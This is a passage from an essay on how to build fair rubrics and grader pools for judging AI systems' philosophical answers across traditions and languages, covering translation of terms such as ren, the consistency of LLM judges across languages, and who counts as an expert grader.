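A Nyāya debater would recognize much of what Buffalo's university rubric requires, including reasons for key claims and replies to counterarguments, so these standards are not peculiar to analytic philosophy. But the rubric also requires the best theses to be "interesting, plausible, novel, sophisticated and clear", and no simple checklist can settle whether a thesis meets that standard. Short criteria therefore seem to miss some of what analytic teachers value too, though they probably miss more of what is valuable in a story by Zhuangzi.

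The format may favour language models more than it favours any tradition. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) used a Korean rubric of 16 criteria, with half of its 100 points for expression. One criterion awarded 5 points for a register that suited the genre and 0 otherwise, and language models' essays received all 5 in 70 of 72 ratings. A criterion that models almost always meet does little to distinguish their good essays from their mediocre ones.

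Holistic grading would not remove the bias. As Chen and colleagues point out, a single overall score comes without a stated reason, and cues unrelated to meaning can sway the judge. An analytic philosopher could give Zhuangzi a low mark because he seemed strange, and nobody could tell that this was the reason. With separate criteria, a Daoist can at least see which one lowered the score and object to it. The best compromise is probably to use short criteria for what they capture well and add an overall judgment from a reader trained in the tradition.

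The builders could measure the bias by asking specialists in each tradition to rank a set of essays and asking other graders to score the same essays with short criteria. If the scores matched the specialists' rankings for analytic essays but not for phenomenological ones, the builders would have good evidence of bias.

### Quarrels inside a tradition

A rubric can also favor one side of a dispute within a tradition. The StoicLLM criterion on passions follows Chrysippus, who held that emotions such as fear and distress rest on mistaken judgments. Posidonius, a later Stoic, found parts of this account inadequate, though scholars dispute whether he revised it or only changed the emphasis. If he revised it, an answer that gave his view would lose points under this criterion, even though he was a leading Stoic.

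Phenomenology has the same problem. Husserl wanted philosophers to suspend their assumptions about whether the things they describe exist. His student Martin Heidegger thought this treated people as too detached from the world, when they are already involved in it. A criterion that required either philosopher's approach would penalize the other.

The builders could write a criterion that accepts either side's view, but it would be vaguer and so easier to satisfy, as the rewritten MoReBench rubrics suggest. They could instead write a rubric for each side, but then they must decide again how many votes the tradition gets. Or they could give the score a narrower name, such as "agreement with Chrysippus's ethics", which would be more accurate but less impressive.

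StoicLLM's rubric would be a poor guide to philosophical quality. An answer gets the lowest mark on a criterion if it either omits the theme or contradicts it. A brilliant objection to the Stoic theory of the passions would therefore score the same on that criterion as an answer that never mentioned the passions. Panaetius, a leading Stoic, rejected the school's doctrine that fire periodically consumes the cosmos. Under a rubric for Stoic physics based on Chrysippus's books, he would have lost points for disagreeing, however good his reasons were.

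## The language of grading and concepts without equivalents

Builders have to write a rubric in some language, and its criteria may not mean quite the same thing when translated. In the invented example, System A would win if translation lowered System B's Confucian score by more than 5 points and left A's unchanged.

### Four places where language enters

Suppose the builders ask both systems whether someone can know how to swim without being able to swim. The question itself depends on English, because Japanese speakers normally describe that ability with a word for "can" rather than a verb for knowing. If one system writes better than the other in the language of the answer, the score will partly reflect fluency. The rubric may be in English even when the answer is in Japanese. Graders may also reason in a language other than the answer's. A bilingual person can read a Japanese answer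 and weigh it in English, and researchers often give LLM judges English instructions for texts in other languages.

With two languages, these four places can be filled in sixteen ways. If one of the languages is Japanese, a developer who claimed to have "tested the system in Japanese" could mean any of the fifteen that use Japanese in at least one place.

### What "untranslatable" means

The French philosopher Barbara Cassin directed the *Dictionary of Untranslatables*, which first appeared in 2004 and covers about 1,500 philosophical words. Cailloce (2015), in *Linguistic Diversity*, quotes her definition of an untranslatable as a word that "never ceases (not) to be translated". People do translate it, but they find the result unsatisfactory and try again. An essay in Publishers Weekly adds that translators sometimes succeed rather well but keep going because they feel they could do better.

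One of Cassin's examples is the Russian word *pravda*. Translators usually render it as "truth", but she says it primarily means justice, and that Russian has another word, *istina*, for the accuracy that the French *vérité* suggests. If a rubric rewarded answers that "put truth first", its Russian translator would have to choose between the two words. An essay about giving everyone their due might score well if the rubric said *pravda* and badly if it said *istina*.

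Cassin also rejects the idea, which she associates with her Heideggerian teachers, that only Greek and German are fit for real philosophy. She describes the foreign editions of her dictionary as adaptations, because each new language creates its own difficulties. The Arabic edition, for instance, concentrates on political terms and adds an article on sharia. A grading scheme would likewise need a separate list of difficult terms for each pair of languages.

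### One Confucian answer in two translations

The central Confucian term *ren* (仁) is a good test case. In the *Analects*, James Legge translated it as "virtue", Arthur Waley as "Goodness", and D. C. Lau as "benevolence" (Kallio 2024, *The Dialogue between Confucianism and its Translations*).

Imagine that a user asks how to treat a colleague who has insulted him, and that a system replies in Chinese:

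克己復禮為仁。勿逞一時之怒，仍當以禮相待。

The first sentence comes from the *Analects*, and the second applies it to the user's problem. A Confucian could reasonably consider this sound advice. The rubric is in English, and one of its criteria requires the answer to appeal to concern for other people.

| Rendering of *ren* | English version of the answer | Appeals to concern for others? |
|---|---|---|
| Legge's "virtue" | To master yourself and return to propriety is virtue. Do not give way to a moment's anger, but go on treating him with propriety. | No |
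| Lau's "benevolence" | To master yourself and return to propriety is benevolence. Do not give way to a moment's anger, but go on treating him with propriety. | Yes |

The system wrote the same thing in both cases, so the translator decided whether it passed. If the Confucian rubric had 20 equal criteria and B failed this one on every answer, its Confucian score would fall from 65 to 60 and the two systems would tie.

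Scholars disagree about how to translate *ren*, which makes it hard to grade by the correct translation alone. Kallio thinks that in the *Analects* the word mostly refers to honourable conduct by members of the knightly class, and that "benevolence" in a general sense fits only much later Confucians. On his view, the answer passes under Lau's translation because of a meaning the word acquired centuries later. But the encyclopedia article *Chinese Philosophy* cites a passage in which Confucius identifies *ren* with caring for people, and it describes a much broader meaning elsewhere in the book. *Reconsidering ren as virtue and benevolence* (Rudebusch 2013) rejects both standard translations and proposes "humane courtesy", under which the answer might or might not earn the point.

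In the passage about caring for people, Confucius's whole answer is two characters, 愛人. Legge translated it as "to love all men", and Kallio as "care about others". Nothing in the Chinese corresponds to Legge's "all", and Kallio argues that the "others" in the *Analects* are usually the ruler or one's peers. Under a criterion that required impartial concern for everyone, Confucius would therefore get credit in Legge's translation but probably not in Kallio's.

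Using one English word per Chinese term would not help much, because the meaning of *ren* changes between texts. When Kallio translated Confucian classics into Finnish, he used words meaning roughly "honourability" for the *Analects*, "fraternality" for the *Mencius* and "decorum" for the *Xunzi*. In an early text found at Guodian, someone who loves his family but neglects worthy people still has *ren*, so Kallio would translate the word there as "kinship". An answer based on that text could be excellent Confucian scholarship and still fail any criterion that equated *ren* with benevolence.

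### Whether one translation can be right

In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that different translations of a language can fit everything its speakers say and do, and that no further fact makes one of them correct. He imagined a linguist who hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The linguist could translate the word as "rabbit" or as "undetached rabbit parts", and could make either choice fit by adjusting the rest of the dictionary.

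The dispute about how to translate *ren* is less radical than the problem Quine raised, because scholars can still find new manuscripts, compare passages and discover that a rendering fits badly. But if Quine was right, more than one translation could fit all the evidence. The builders would then have to pick one, though they could at least use the same one for every system.

Donald Davidson, who was strongly influenced by Quine, attacked the opposite worry, that speakers of different languages might have concepts too different to compare. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he argued that we could not recognize sounds as a language unless we could interpret most of them, which requires crediting the speakers with many beliefs that we think are true. We can identify a disagreement about *ren* only because we agree with Confucians about anger, colleagues and insults.

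This is a good reason to think that graders can understand other traditions. But Davidson's method is risky for a grading scheme, because a translator who interprets a strange sentence so that it comes out true will rely on their own idea of what is true. An English-speaking philosopher might charitably interpret a Confucian claim about ritual as a familiar one about respect for persons, and the graders would then give it high marks for the wrong reason.

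The linguist Anna Wierzbicka argues that English-speaking scholars treat words such as "fair", "reasonable" and "evidence" as neutral, although their meanings are peculiar to English. If she is right, the problem also affects rubrics that nobody has translated. One of the five theories in *MoReBench* depends on which principles people could "reasonably" reject, and a grader who thinks in another language may have no ready equivalent for that concept. Wierzbicka proposes explaining difficult words with a few dozen simple ones, such as "good", "want" and "know", which she believes every language has. That could produce clearer rubrics, but the explanations tend to be long, and some linguists doubt that the simple words mean the same thing in every language.

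The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu advised African philosophers to test a problem by restating it in their own language and seeing whether it still made sense. In English, it seems informative to say that a statement is true if it corresponds to the facts. Wiredu argued that in Akan, his first language, the natural way to express both "true" and "a fact" is to say that something is so. In Akan, then, the claim amounts to little more than saying that what is so is so. He concluded that a problem that fails the test may depend more on a particular language than philosophers had realized, but not that they should drop every such problem.

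The builders could apply Wiredu's test to a rubric. If a criterion becomes trivial or unintelligible in a tradition's own language, they should suspect that it doesn't express one of that tradition's standards. A few bilingual readers could test a whole rubric within days. The test could also wrongly flag some criteria, since philosophers sometimes invent terms because ordinary language lacks them.

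### Knowing how to ski in English and Japanese

Wiredu relied mainly on his own command of Akan, while Masaharu Mizumoto, a Japanese epistemologist, has tested ordinary speakers. Mizumoto has argued that Japanese has two verbs for knowing, *shiru* and *wakaru*, and that neither means exactly the same as "know".

Mizumoto and two colleagues told English and Japanese speakers about Tom, who has never skied but has read all of a beginner's book and repeatedly watched skiing videos. Only 18% of the English speakers said that Tom knows how to ski. Among the Japanese speakers, 58% said so when the question used *shiru* and 57% when it used *wakaru*. In another story, a surgeon secretly operates on Ken, a boy who sings out of tune, and he then sings perfectly without knowing why. 70% of the English speakers said Ken knows how to sing well, compared with 22% of the Japanese speakers for *shiru* and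 14% for *wakaru*. Later surveys that gave each participant only one story found even larger gaps.

The Japanese participants attributed knowledge to Tom more often than English speakers did, and to Ken less often, so they were not simply more generous. Apparently, "knowing how" in Japanese is closer to knowing what one should do, while in English it is closer to being able to do it. The results for Tom were almost the same with either verb, so that difference seems to come from the whole expression rather than the verb.

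The experiments therefore don't settle whether either verb matches "know" when people talk about knowing facts. In *Is KNOW a human universal?*, Farese (2018) defends a position close to Wierzbicka's. Using a Japanese corpus and contemporary Japanese literature, he argues that *shiru* means exactly the same as "know" and that *wakaru* expresses a more complex concept, which speakers can explain by using *shiru*. Mizumoto published a reply in 2021.

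The skiing results matter to graders even if Farese is right. Philosophers have argued since Gilbert Ryle's work in the 1940s about whether knowing how to do something consists in knowing facts. An English rubric on this debate might require an answer to say that Tom does not know how to ski. If a system wrote in Japanese that Tom does know how, most of the Japanese participants would agree with it, but a grader applying the translated criterion would mark it wrong. These participants were ordinary speakers, and trained philosophers might answer differently. Even so, a builder could easily assume that the way English speakers use "know how" shows what knowledge is.

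### LLM judges in different languages

An LLM judge is one possible solution, since it is inexpensive and can read many languages. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested whether judges reach the same verdict when only the language changes. They gave five models matching texts from five tasks, including question answering, maths problems and summarization, in 25 languages in total. The instructions were in English. Every answer was the dataset's own reference answer, so an ideal judge would have accepted them all.

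To measure consistency, Fu and Liu treated each language as if it were a separate grader and calculated Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is how often the verdicts agree and Pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Fu and Liu report an average kappa of about 0.3. The plain mean of their published values is lower, at about 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.

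Low kappas like these can be misleading when nearly all the verdicts are the same. On one question-answering task, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers and had a kappa of only 0.14. Those figures imply that its verdicts in any two languages agreed about 96% of the time. GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the study, 0.54, on a summarizing task where its verdicts agreed only about 79% of the time. The study shows inconsistency, but it is hard to tell from the average kappa how often a change of language would change a verdict. Because all the answers were correct, the study also doesn't show whether the judges could spot a bad answer in each language.

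Judges' verdicts tended to match their own English verdicts more closely in European languages such as German and Spanish. On maths problems, one model's verdicts in Telugu, a major language of southern India, agreed with its English verdicts barely more often than chance would predict. Asking GPT-4o to explain its grades made them more consistent. A more detailed rubric did not reliably help, and on question answering it lowered the kappa from 0.32 to 0.22 when the judge also gave explanations. This is discouraging for a scheme that relies on detailed rubrics, although Fu and Liu suspect that models could already grade such common tasks without a detailed rubric.

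Newer judges look much better on factual questions. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) compared judges' decisions on the same multiple-choice material in English and 22 other languages. GPT-6.1's verdicts in the other languages matched its English ones 97.8% of the time, compared with 93.4% for Jev, a cheaper judge, and 85.7% for a Qwen model. Jev fell further behind GPT-6.1 in most languages with little training data, though it reached 96.8% in Albanian. These percentages are not comparable with Fu and Liu's kappas, so they don't measure how much judges have improved since 2025.

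Weaker judges are still inconsistent across languages. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), an untrained judge's kappa across languages ranged from 0.20 to 0.55 on six datasets. Taking a majority vote of its verdicts in different languages raised accuracy by about a point on four datasets but lowered it by 10 and 17 points on the other two. A vote can lower accuracy if the judge makes the same mistake in most languages.

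*Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (2026) examined open-ended writing in Finno-Ugric languages, the family that includes Finnish and Hungarian. An LLM judge with English instructions scored the texts for grammar, readability, coherence and fluency, and the researchers checked whether the systems ranked the same in each language. The rankings varied, but some of the variation may have come from systems that write better in one language than in another. The review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a study in which LLM judges agreed with humans less often in Bengali and Odia, and lists work in which nobody had checked the judge against humans.

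One obvious option is to change the language of the instructions. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) compared nine ways of wording the instructions, some of which varied their language relative to the text, using 1.07 million scores from four judges in 27 languages. It found that the effects depended on the judge, so builders would need to test the one they planned to use.

None of these experiments involved philosophy, and their ideal of consistency may not carry over to it. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* says that scores should reflect an output's quality, not its language. That is right for arithmetic, because a sum is the same in Telugu and English. But a judge that gave the same verdict about Tom in English and Japanese would contradict most speakers of one language or the other. Measuring agreement with a judge's English verdicts also makes English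 the reference point, which Wierzbicka objects to. Perfect agreement could mean that the judge understands both languages equally well, or that it applies English concepts in both.

### What English-language philosophers cite

Human graders may also have English as their reference point. *The Insularity of Anglophone Philosophy* (Schwitzgebel, Huang and colleagues, 2018) analyzes the references in 93 recent articles from twelve leading English-language philosophy journals. Of 3,556 citations, only 90, or 3%, were to works originally written in another language, a count that includes every citation of Plato, Descartes and Kant. 73% of the articles cited no such works. Of the 2,166 citations of work published since 2000, one was to a work not written in English.

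Philosophers who write in other languages cite more widely, and perhaps read more widely too. In a sample of leading Chinese-language journals, 51% of citations were to works written in Chinese and 31% to works in English. Without three journals on the history of Chinese philosophy, the shares were 32% for Chinese and 44% for English. In leading Spanish-language journals, 20% of citations were to works written in Spanish and 44% to works in English.

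The English-language sample dates from 2016. A citation count is an imperfect measure of what people have read, and it doesn't show that the neglected work is good. Schwitzgebel and colleagues leave open whether English-language philosophers have a good reason for citing so little of it. The three Chinese history journals cited works in their own language just as heavily, at 98% of citations, so specialists in any tradition may know little outside it.

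Still, the figures suggest that a panel of philosophers who publish in leading English-language journals would often read Confucian or phenomenological work as outsiders. They might not notice if a translator made an answer sound more familiar. Chinese and Spanish philosophers seem more likely to know both sides of a comparison, which makes them promising bilingual graders.

### Three ways to organize the grading

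Translating everything into English is the cheapest design. The builders need one rubric for each tradition and can use the same English-speaking graders or LLM judge throughout. They still have to pay for translation, but a machine can do most of it. The typical error, as in the *ren* example, is that a system gains or loses points because of a translator's choice of word. Graders who see only the English cannot detect this. It often shifts many scores in the same direction, so adding questions won't average it out.

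Builders who grade in the original language instead avoid translating the answers, but they need a separate rubric and group of graders for each language, which is expensive, and each system has to answer every question several times. It may also be unclear which language is the original. Confucius's followers wrote in classical Chinese, present-day Confucians mostly write in modern languages, and many Nyāya specialists publish in English about texts in Sanskrit.

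The main danger of grading in the original language is that scores may not be comparable. A 65 from strict Chinese graders might represent better work than a 70 from lenient German ones, and a system could score badly because its Chinese is clumsy. The builders could translate ten answers into every language, have every group grade them, and raise the scores of any group that gave consistently lower marks. But this assumes that each answer is equally good in every language, and the *ren* example shows that this can easily be false.

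The remaining design uses bilingual graders and leaves difficult terms untranslated, with a gloss for each. A gloss on *ren* might list honourable conduct, care for others and goodness in general as possible meanings, depending on the text. Graders read the answer in Chinese and use the gloss to apply the rubric. People who know both languages and the tradition are scarce, and scholars must work through old disputes to write the glosses. Every grader will repeat any mistake in a gloss, so close agreement between graders could be falsely reassuring.

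One precaution is to list rival readings in the gloss and accept an answer that meets the criterion under any reading the scholars consider defensible. Graders would record which reading they used. This makes the rubric more lenient, but a system no longer loses points because the scheme's builders preferred Legge's translation to Lau's.

Bilingual grading with glosses seems best for answers that turn on a term like *ren*, but it would be wasteful for other answers. A sensible compromise is to grade everything in English and have bilingual graders also mark a random sample in the original language. If the two sets of scores differ by more than the score gap between the systems being compared, the English result is unreliable. The bilingual graders would then have to review the disputed answers and decide whether the translator made a mistake or the two languages have different concepts.

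## Who grades

The builders can recruit specialists in the tradition, philosophers in general, lay readers or LLM judges to apply the rubric, and each kind of grader notices different things. In the Chinese answer about the insulting colleague, a specialist would recognize the line from the *Analects* and know that scholars dispute its key term. A philosopher from another field might miss the quotation but notice that the answer gives no argument for its advice. A lay reader could say whether the advice is clear and whether they would follow it. An LLM judge could check 20 criteria in seconds and repeat this for thousands of answers.

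### Experts who could not spot Dennett

Specialists can fail to recognize the work of the philosopher they study, even though they seem the obvious choice as graders. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser and their colleague Matthew Crosby fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on most of the writings of the philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten questions and collected four answers to each from the model. *Results* (2022), a post on Schwitzgebel's blog, The Splintered Mind, reports how often people could pick Dennett's answer out of the five.

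| Group | People | Average correct | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett | 25 | 5.1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Readers of the blog | 302 | 4.8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Online participants with college degrees | 98 | 1.2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Schwitzgebel and Strasser had expected the experts to get at least eight right. The blog readers did almost as well as the experts, but 57% of them had graduate degrees in philosophy.

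Dennett was a compatibilist, meaning he thought we can have free will even if earlier causes determine everything we do. When asked about free will, he wrote a short, joking reply about institutionalizing people who couldn't weigh reasons. Eleven of the 25 experts mistook an imitation for his answer. It began by distinguishing types of freedom, which is a standard compatibilist move. The experts may have compared each answer with a summary of his position, and the imitation fitted that summary better than his own reply did. A specialist who graded this way would reward orthodox answers and penalize original ones.

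However, the experts had to identify who wrote an answer, while a grader has to judge how good it is. The experts also rated Dennett's answers as more typical of him than GPT-3's, at 3.5 against 2.3 on a five-point scale. They would surely have been better at telling the two apart with longer texts or a chance to ask follow-up questions, though current models would be harder to distinguish from Dennett.

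### When graders know that a model wrote it

Philosophers may also change their standards as they get used to AI. The study behind the 1-to-5 rubric for philosophical texts followed 16 philosophy scholars for three years as they assessed anonymized answers and gave interviews about AI's part in philosophical discussion. Weinberg (2026) reports in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, that the scholars increasingly recognized the formal competence of AI systems but also narrowed what they counted as genuinely philosophical.

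The scholars may have learned that fluent prose can have little thought behind it, or they may have raised their standards to keep AI from meeting them. A sample of sixteen people is too small to show which explanation is right, but either would make scores from different years hard to compare. A scheme that runs for several years should therefore have its graders re-mark a few old answers each year, without telling them which ones are old.

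Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* quotes Schwitzgebel's argument that an expert's authorship is evidence that a view deserves attention, even if a model could have produced the same words. This is a sensible reason to consider who wrote a text when deciding what to read, but it is less relevant to graders, who have to read the answer anyway.

A commenter on that post describes a bias that would matter more. Before AI, the commenter trusted that a difficult passage would make sense and reward the effort, but no longer has that confidence when Claude wrote it. A grader with the same habit would be less patient with a model's phenomenology than with equally difficult Heidegger. Analytic answers would probably suffer less, because they usually state each step. Telling graders that a model wrote everything could therefore lower a system's phenomenological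 score more than its analytic one.

Blind grading is the usual remedy, but it is getting harder. *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia* (Weinberg 2026) describes a preprint that tested whether leading models could identify the author of a single text. According to the preprint, they can tell whether a human or an AI wrote it and, if an AI did, which company made that AI. The best of them, Claude Fable 5.2, also named the human author of 56% of private peer reviews. An LLM judge might therefore recognize text from its own company's models even after the builders had removed every label.

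The human graders would also risk being identified from their comments. A scheme might have only five Nyāya specialists, and a developer unhappy with a low score could ask a model which of them wrote the comments. The builders could publish scores without comments, but then nobody could check the graders' reasons.

Human graders may also use LLMs without saying so. In *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, Weinberg (2026) notes that AI-written referee reports have already appeared at philosophy journals. So builders who pay specialists to grade could end up with an LLM judge they didn't choose.

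### What lay readers can judge

Lay readers are plentiful and inexpensive to recruit, and they are the people a system has to help if its purpose is to advise the public. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) used lay readers to compare models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. Assessors recruited online saw pairs of responses to a moral problem and said which was better in five respects, such as identifying what mattered morally and drawing a clear conclusion.

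The first experiment had 590 assessors and 12 problems from published collections. No model did significantly worse than the lay respondents, and GPT-4o did significantly better in four respects. The second had 586 assessors and 12 new stories, in which the morally important details were mixed with irrelevant ones. Three of the six models were significantly worse than the lay respondents at finding the important details. The professional philosophers were no better than the lay respondents in any respect.

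One explanation is that philosophical training does little for everyday moral problems. Another is that lay assessors can't see what the training adds. The experiment can't separate the two because only lay readers judged the philosophers' answers. Having philosophers grade the same pairs would help.

The comparison may also have disadvantaged the philosophers. For each story, Kilov and colleagues used the best of three answers from philosophers but, it seems, the best of about five from lay people. They recruited the philosophers through their own professional networks for their expertise in analytic moral philosophy, so the result can't be generalized to Confucians or phenomenologists. They also acknowledge that differences in style between humans and models may have swayed the assessors. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now well out of date.

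The assessors agreed with each other only modestly. In the second experiment, an average of 73% chose the majority's option on each item, but with only eight or nine assessors per item, coin tosses would have produced an average majority of about 64%. The researchers confirmed that the agreement was better than chance.

### What LLM judges add

LLM judges don't get tired, which is an important advantage. Matthew Braham, another commenter on the Daily Nous post about AI-written philosophy, compared his own marking of one ethics exam question on 49 scripts with Claude's, and concluded that Claude had done better. He had missed things, been more lenient at some times than others, and favoured neat handwriting. But the answers were only about 30 words long and his lectures had included the correct ones, so the task was closer to marking a quiz than to judging a philosophy essay.

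*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) found that GPT-4's preferences between chatbot answers matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. It also found that LLM judges could favour longer answers and whichever answer came first. Builders can correct for order by showing the judge each pair in both orders. Matching people in general is a poor test of a judge for a pluralist scheme, because a judge could match most users and still misjudge what Confucians value.

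Software can check some things more reliably than any of these graders. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a prototype AI system for philosophical questions that uses Lean, a program for checking formal proofs. Once someone has translated an argument's premises and conclusion into Lean's formal language, Lean can confirm that the conclusion follows, but not that the premises are true or the translation is faithful. A phenomenological description may have no conclusion to check.

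An LLM judge may also have philosophical tastes. Daily Nous' *New AI Model Has a Taste for Philosophy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's document on Claude Mythos Preview identifies the philosophers the model brings up most often. This doesn't show that the model would give their followers higher marks. The builders could test for that by having it grade pairs of essays that differ only in which philosopher they credit with an idea.

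A scheme that uses Claude as a judge also relies on the people who shaped Claude. Anthropic trains Claude on a "constitution", a document describing the values and judgment Claude should have. According to W Magazine's *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, the readers who gave feedback on it included philosophers, legal scholars, AI researchers and two Catholic priests. Amanda Askell, its primary author, hopes to consult many more groups and says she is sure that Anthropic is missing useful insights from some traditions. Even if a scheme has perfect quotas for its human graders, this narrower group's choices could still affect the grades Claude gives.

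### Close agreement in a uniform pool

When graders are alike, their agreement may show only that they share a taste, though researchers often treat agreement as a sign that the scores are sound. Suppose five analytic philosophers and five phenomenologists each grade Systems A and B for "philosophical quality".

| Grader pool | Marks for A | Marks for B | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic | 88, 89, 90, 91, 92 | 58, 59, 60, 61, 62 | A 90, B 60 |
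| Phenomenological | 38, 39, 40, 41, 42 | 68, 69, 70, 71, 72 | A 40, B 70 |
| All ten | 38 to 92 | 58 to 72 | A 65, B 65 |

Within each pool, graders' scores for the same system differ by at most 4 points, and all graders pick the same winner. But the two pools pick different winners, and combining their results produces a tie. A reader who saw only the analytic pool's results would have no statistical reason to doubt them.

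We can write each mark as

mᵢ(x) = q(x) + t(x) + eᵢ(x)

where mᵢ(x) is the mark that grader i gives to work x, q(x) is the quality that any competent reader would recognize, t(x) is the bonus or penalty from the pool's shared taste, and eᵢ(x) is the grader's individual error. If the errors are independent, averaging the marks of n graders divides their typical size by √n. The term t(x) stays the same however many graders there are, because they all share it. Adding 500 more analytic philosophers would give a very precise estimate of quality and analytic taste combined.

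Dropping graders who often disagree with the rest, a common form of quality control, could make this worse. It would remove a single phenomenologist from an analytic pool first. Careless graders also disagree with the rest, but carelessness should scatter the marks at random, and the marks in the table divide neatly by tradition.

### Who certifies the experts

To avoid a uniform pool, the builders need experts from each tradition, and they have to decide who counts as one. *MoReBench* relied largely on degrees. For Confucianism, that approach would lead to university specialists in Chinese philosophy, many of whom learned the subject partly through histories like Feng Youlan's, which selected what resembled Western philosophy. For Nyāya, the builders could choose academics who publish in English or pandits who learned the Sanskrit texts from a traditional teacher. Each institution certifies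 people according to its own idea of the tradition, so when the builders choose experts they are again choosing what the tradition is, usually without anyone noticing.

The best-known dispute over who should grade philosophy concerns the *Philosophical Gourmet Report*, started by Brian Leiter, which ranks philosophy graduate programmes in the English-speaking world by the reputation of their faculty. Its evaluators score lists of faculty members from 0 to 5 without seeing the university's name, and they may not score their own department. These rules guard against favouritism towards a department but do little to prevent favouritism towards a kind of philosophy. An advisory board nominates the evaluators, and critics such as Brian Bruya argued that a pool recruited this way does not represent the profession. A random sample would include many philosophers who know little about the people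 they are scoring, but choosing evaluators for their knowledge still requires someone to decide whose knowledge counts.

In 2011 Linda Martín Alcoff, Paul Taylor and William Wilkerson published the *Pluralist's Guide to Philosophy Programs* as a rival to the Gourmet Report. It recommended programmes in areas they thought the Gourmet Report served badly, including continental philosophy, American philosophy and feminist philosophy. Leiter and others complained that its advisers on continental philosophy came from their own narrow circle. The guide also assessed how welcoming departments were to women, and critics objected that readers could not inspect the evidence for this. Someone looking for five leading phenomenologists would probably get different names from the two guides, and surveying more of either guide's experts would not resolve the difference.

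Even highly qualified experts can disagree about which facts to examine. Kit Fine and Gideon Rosen, two prominent analytic philosophers, assessed academic philosophy for a Vanderbilt University report in 2026. In Daily Nous' *Major Threats to the Health of Philosophy, Real and Imagined* (2026), Talia Bettcher and Jennifer Saul reply that they were "frankly stunned" by the focus on things like intemperate social media posts and papers that journals did not retract. Their complaint is about which facts Fine and Rosen chose to examine, so a more careful study of the same facts would not answer it.

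A panel that mixes experts from different traditions can still leave each tradition grading its own answers. Michèle Lamont, who found that philosophers claim a monopoly on judging their own field, studied multidisciplinary funding panels for *How Professors Think* (2009). The panellists deferred to whoever knew the subject and tried to judge each proposal by the standards of its own discipline. They also tended to see excellence in work that resembled their own. Deference seems fair, but if three panellists defer to the one Confucian, that person alone decides the mark for every Confucian answer. The builders should therefore collect marks before the panellists talk to each other.

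### How philosophers judge AI work now

So far, most people who judge AI philosophy come from the institutions that judge human philosophy. In August 2026, the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article written mostly by Claude. Simon Goldstein, who teaches at the University of Hong Kong, supplied the thesis, narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments and corrected errors. In *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, he compares his part to that of a "heavy-handed supervisor" writing with a PhD student. The journal lists him as the only author and mentions Claude in the acknowledgments.

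Publication shows that work drafted mainly by a model can meet the standards of a respected journal in moral and political philosophy. It is weaker evidence about Claude's own ability, because the thesis and some of the arguments came from Goldstein. We also can't tell from a single acceptance how often similar articles fail, or what reviewers from another tradition would have thought.

The AI Philosophy Competition is a more direct test. Goodsell and Thornley, two philosophers at the National University of Singapore, invited up to three essays per entrant on any philosophical topic. The essays had to be primarily AI-generated, though entrants could give some guidance, and each entrant had to submit a report on how they produced them. The top prizes are $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and another $5,000 is available for creative methods. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and results are due at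 the end of January 2027.

The announcement named twelve judges and promised more. The names below are grouped roughly by the work they are known for.

- **Mind:** David Chalmers
- **Language:** Herman Cappelen, Matthew Mandelkern and Rachel Sterken
- **Metaphysics and the theory of knowledge:** Cian Dorr, Daniel Greco and John Hawthorne
- **Formal theories of belief and decision:** Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson
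- **Ethics and value theory:** Hilary Greaves, Jake Nebel and Christian Tarsney

The panel is distinguished and covers a wide range of subjects, but all twelve judges work mainly in the analytic tradition. None is known chiefly for work on phenomenology, Confucianism or Nyāya. Entrants can choose their topic, but this makes little difference because an entrant who wants to win will have the model write for these judges. Unless the later additions change the panel considerably, the competition will show how well leading analytic philosophers think AI can write analytic philosophy. That is worth knowing, and the competition doesn't claim to be pluralist.

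According to Daily Nous' *Testing AI's Philosophical Writing with a Contest*, the organizers want to gauge AI's abilities "in a way transparent to the philosophical community". Naming the judges helps, since anyone can look up their work and guess at their tastes. But the announcement mentions no human essays for comparison. Without some, the judges can rank the entries but will struggle to say how the best one compares with good human work.

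Narrow panels have drawn complaints before. When Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-making foundation, announced an essay contest about the risks of advanced AI, the philosopher David Thorstad asked in a comment on the announcement whether it would consider a broader panel of judges. Contest judges may also not know whether a language model wrote an entry. AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* says that only one of 90 entries was obviously just the work of a language model, but there may have been others that were less obvious.

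### The escalating ladder

Human graders may eventually be less capable than the systems they grade. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog proposes what they call an escalating ladder. Human philosophers grade AI models on philosophical competence, and developers use the grades to improve the models. The improved models then grade the next generation, which grades the one after that. The plan depends on people being able to recognize better philosophy than they can produce. Bentham's Bulldog points out that it is easier to see that Derek Parfit's philosophy is very good than to match it.

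That seems right about Parfit, at least for readers trained in his tradition. It is less clear whether those readers could recognize an equally good commentary on the *Nyāya Sūtras*. If the first graders miss some kinds of excellence, developers have no reason to build models that achieve them, and the next graders may miss them too.

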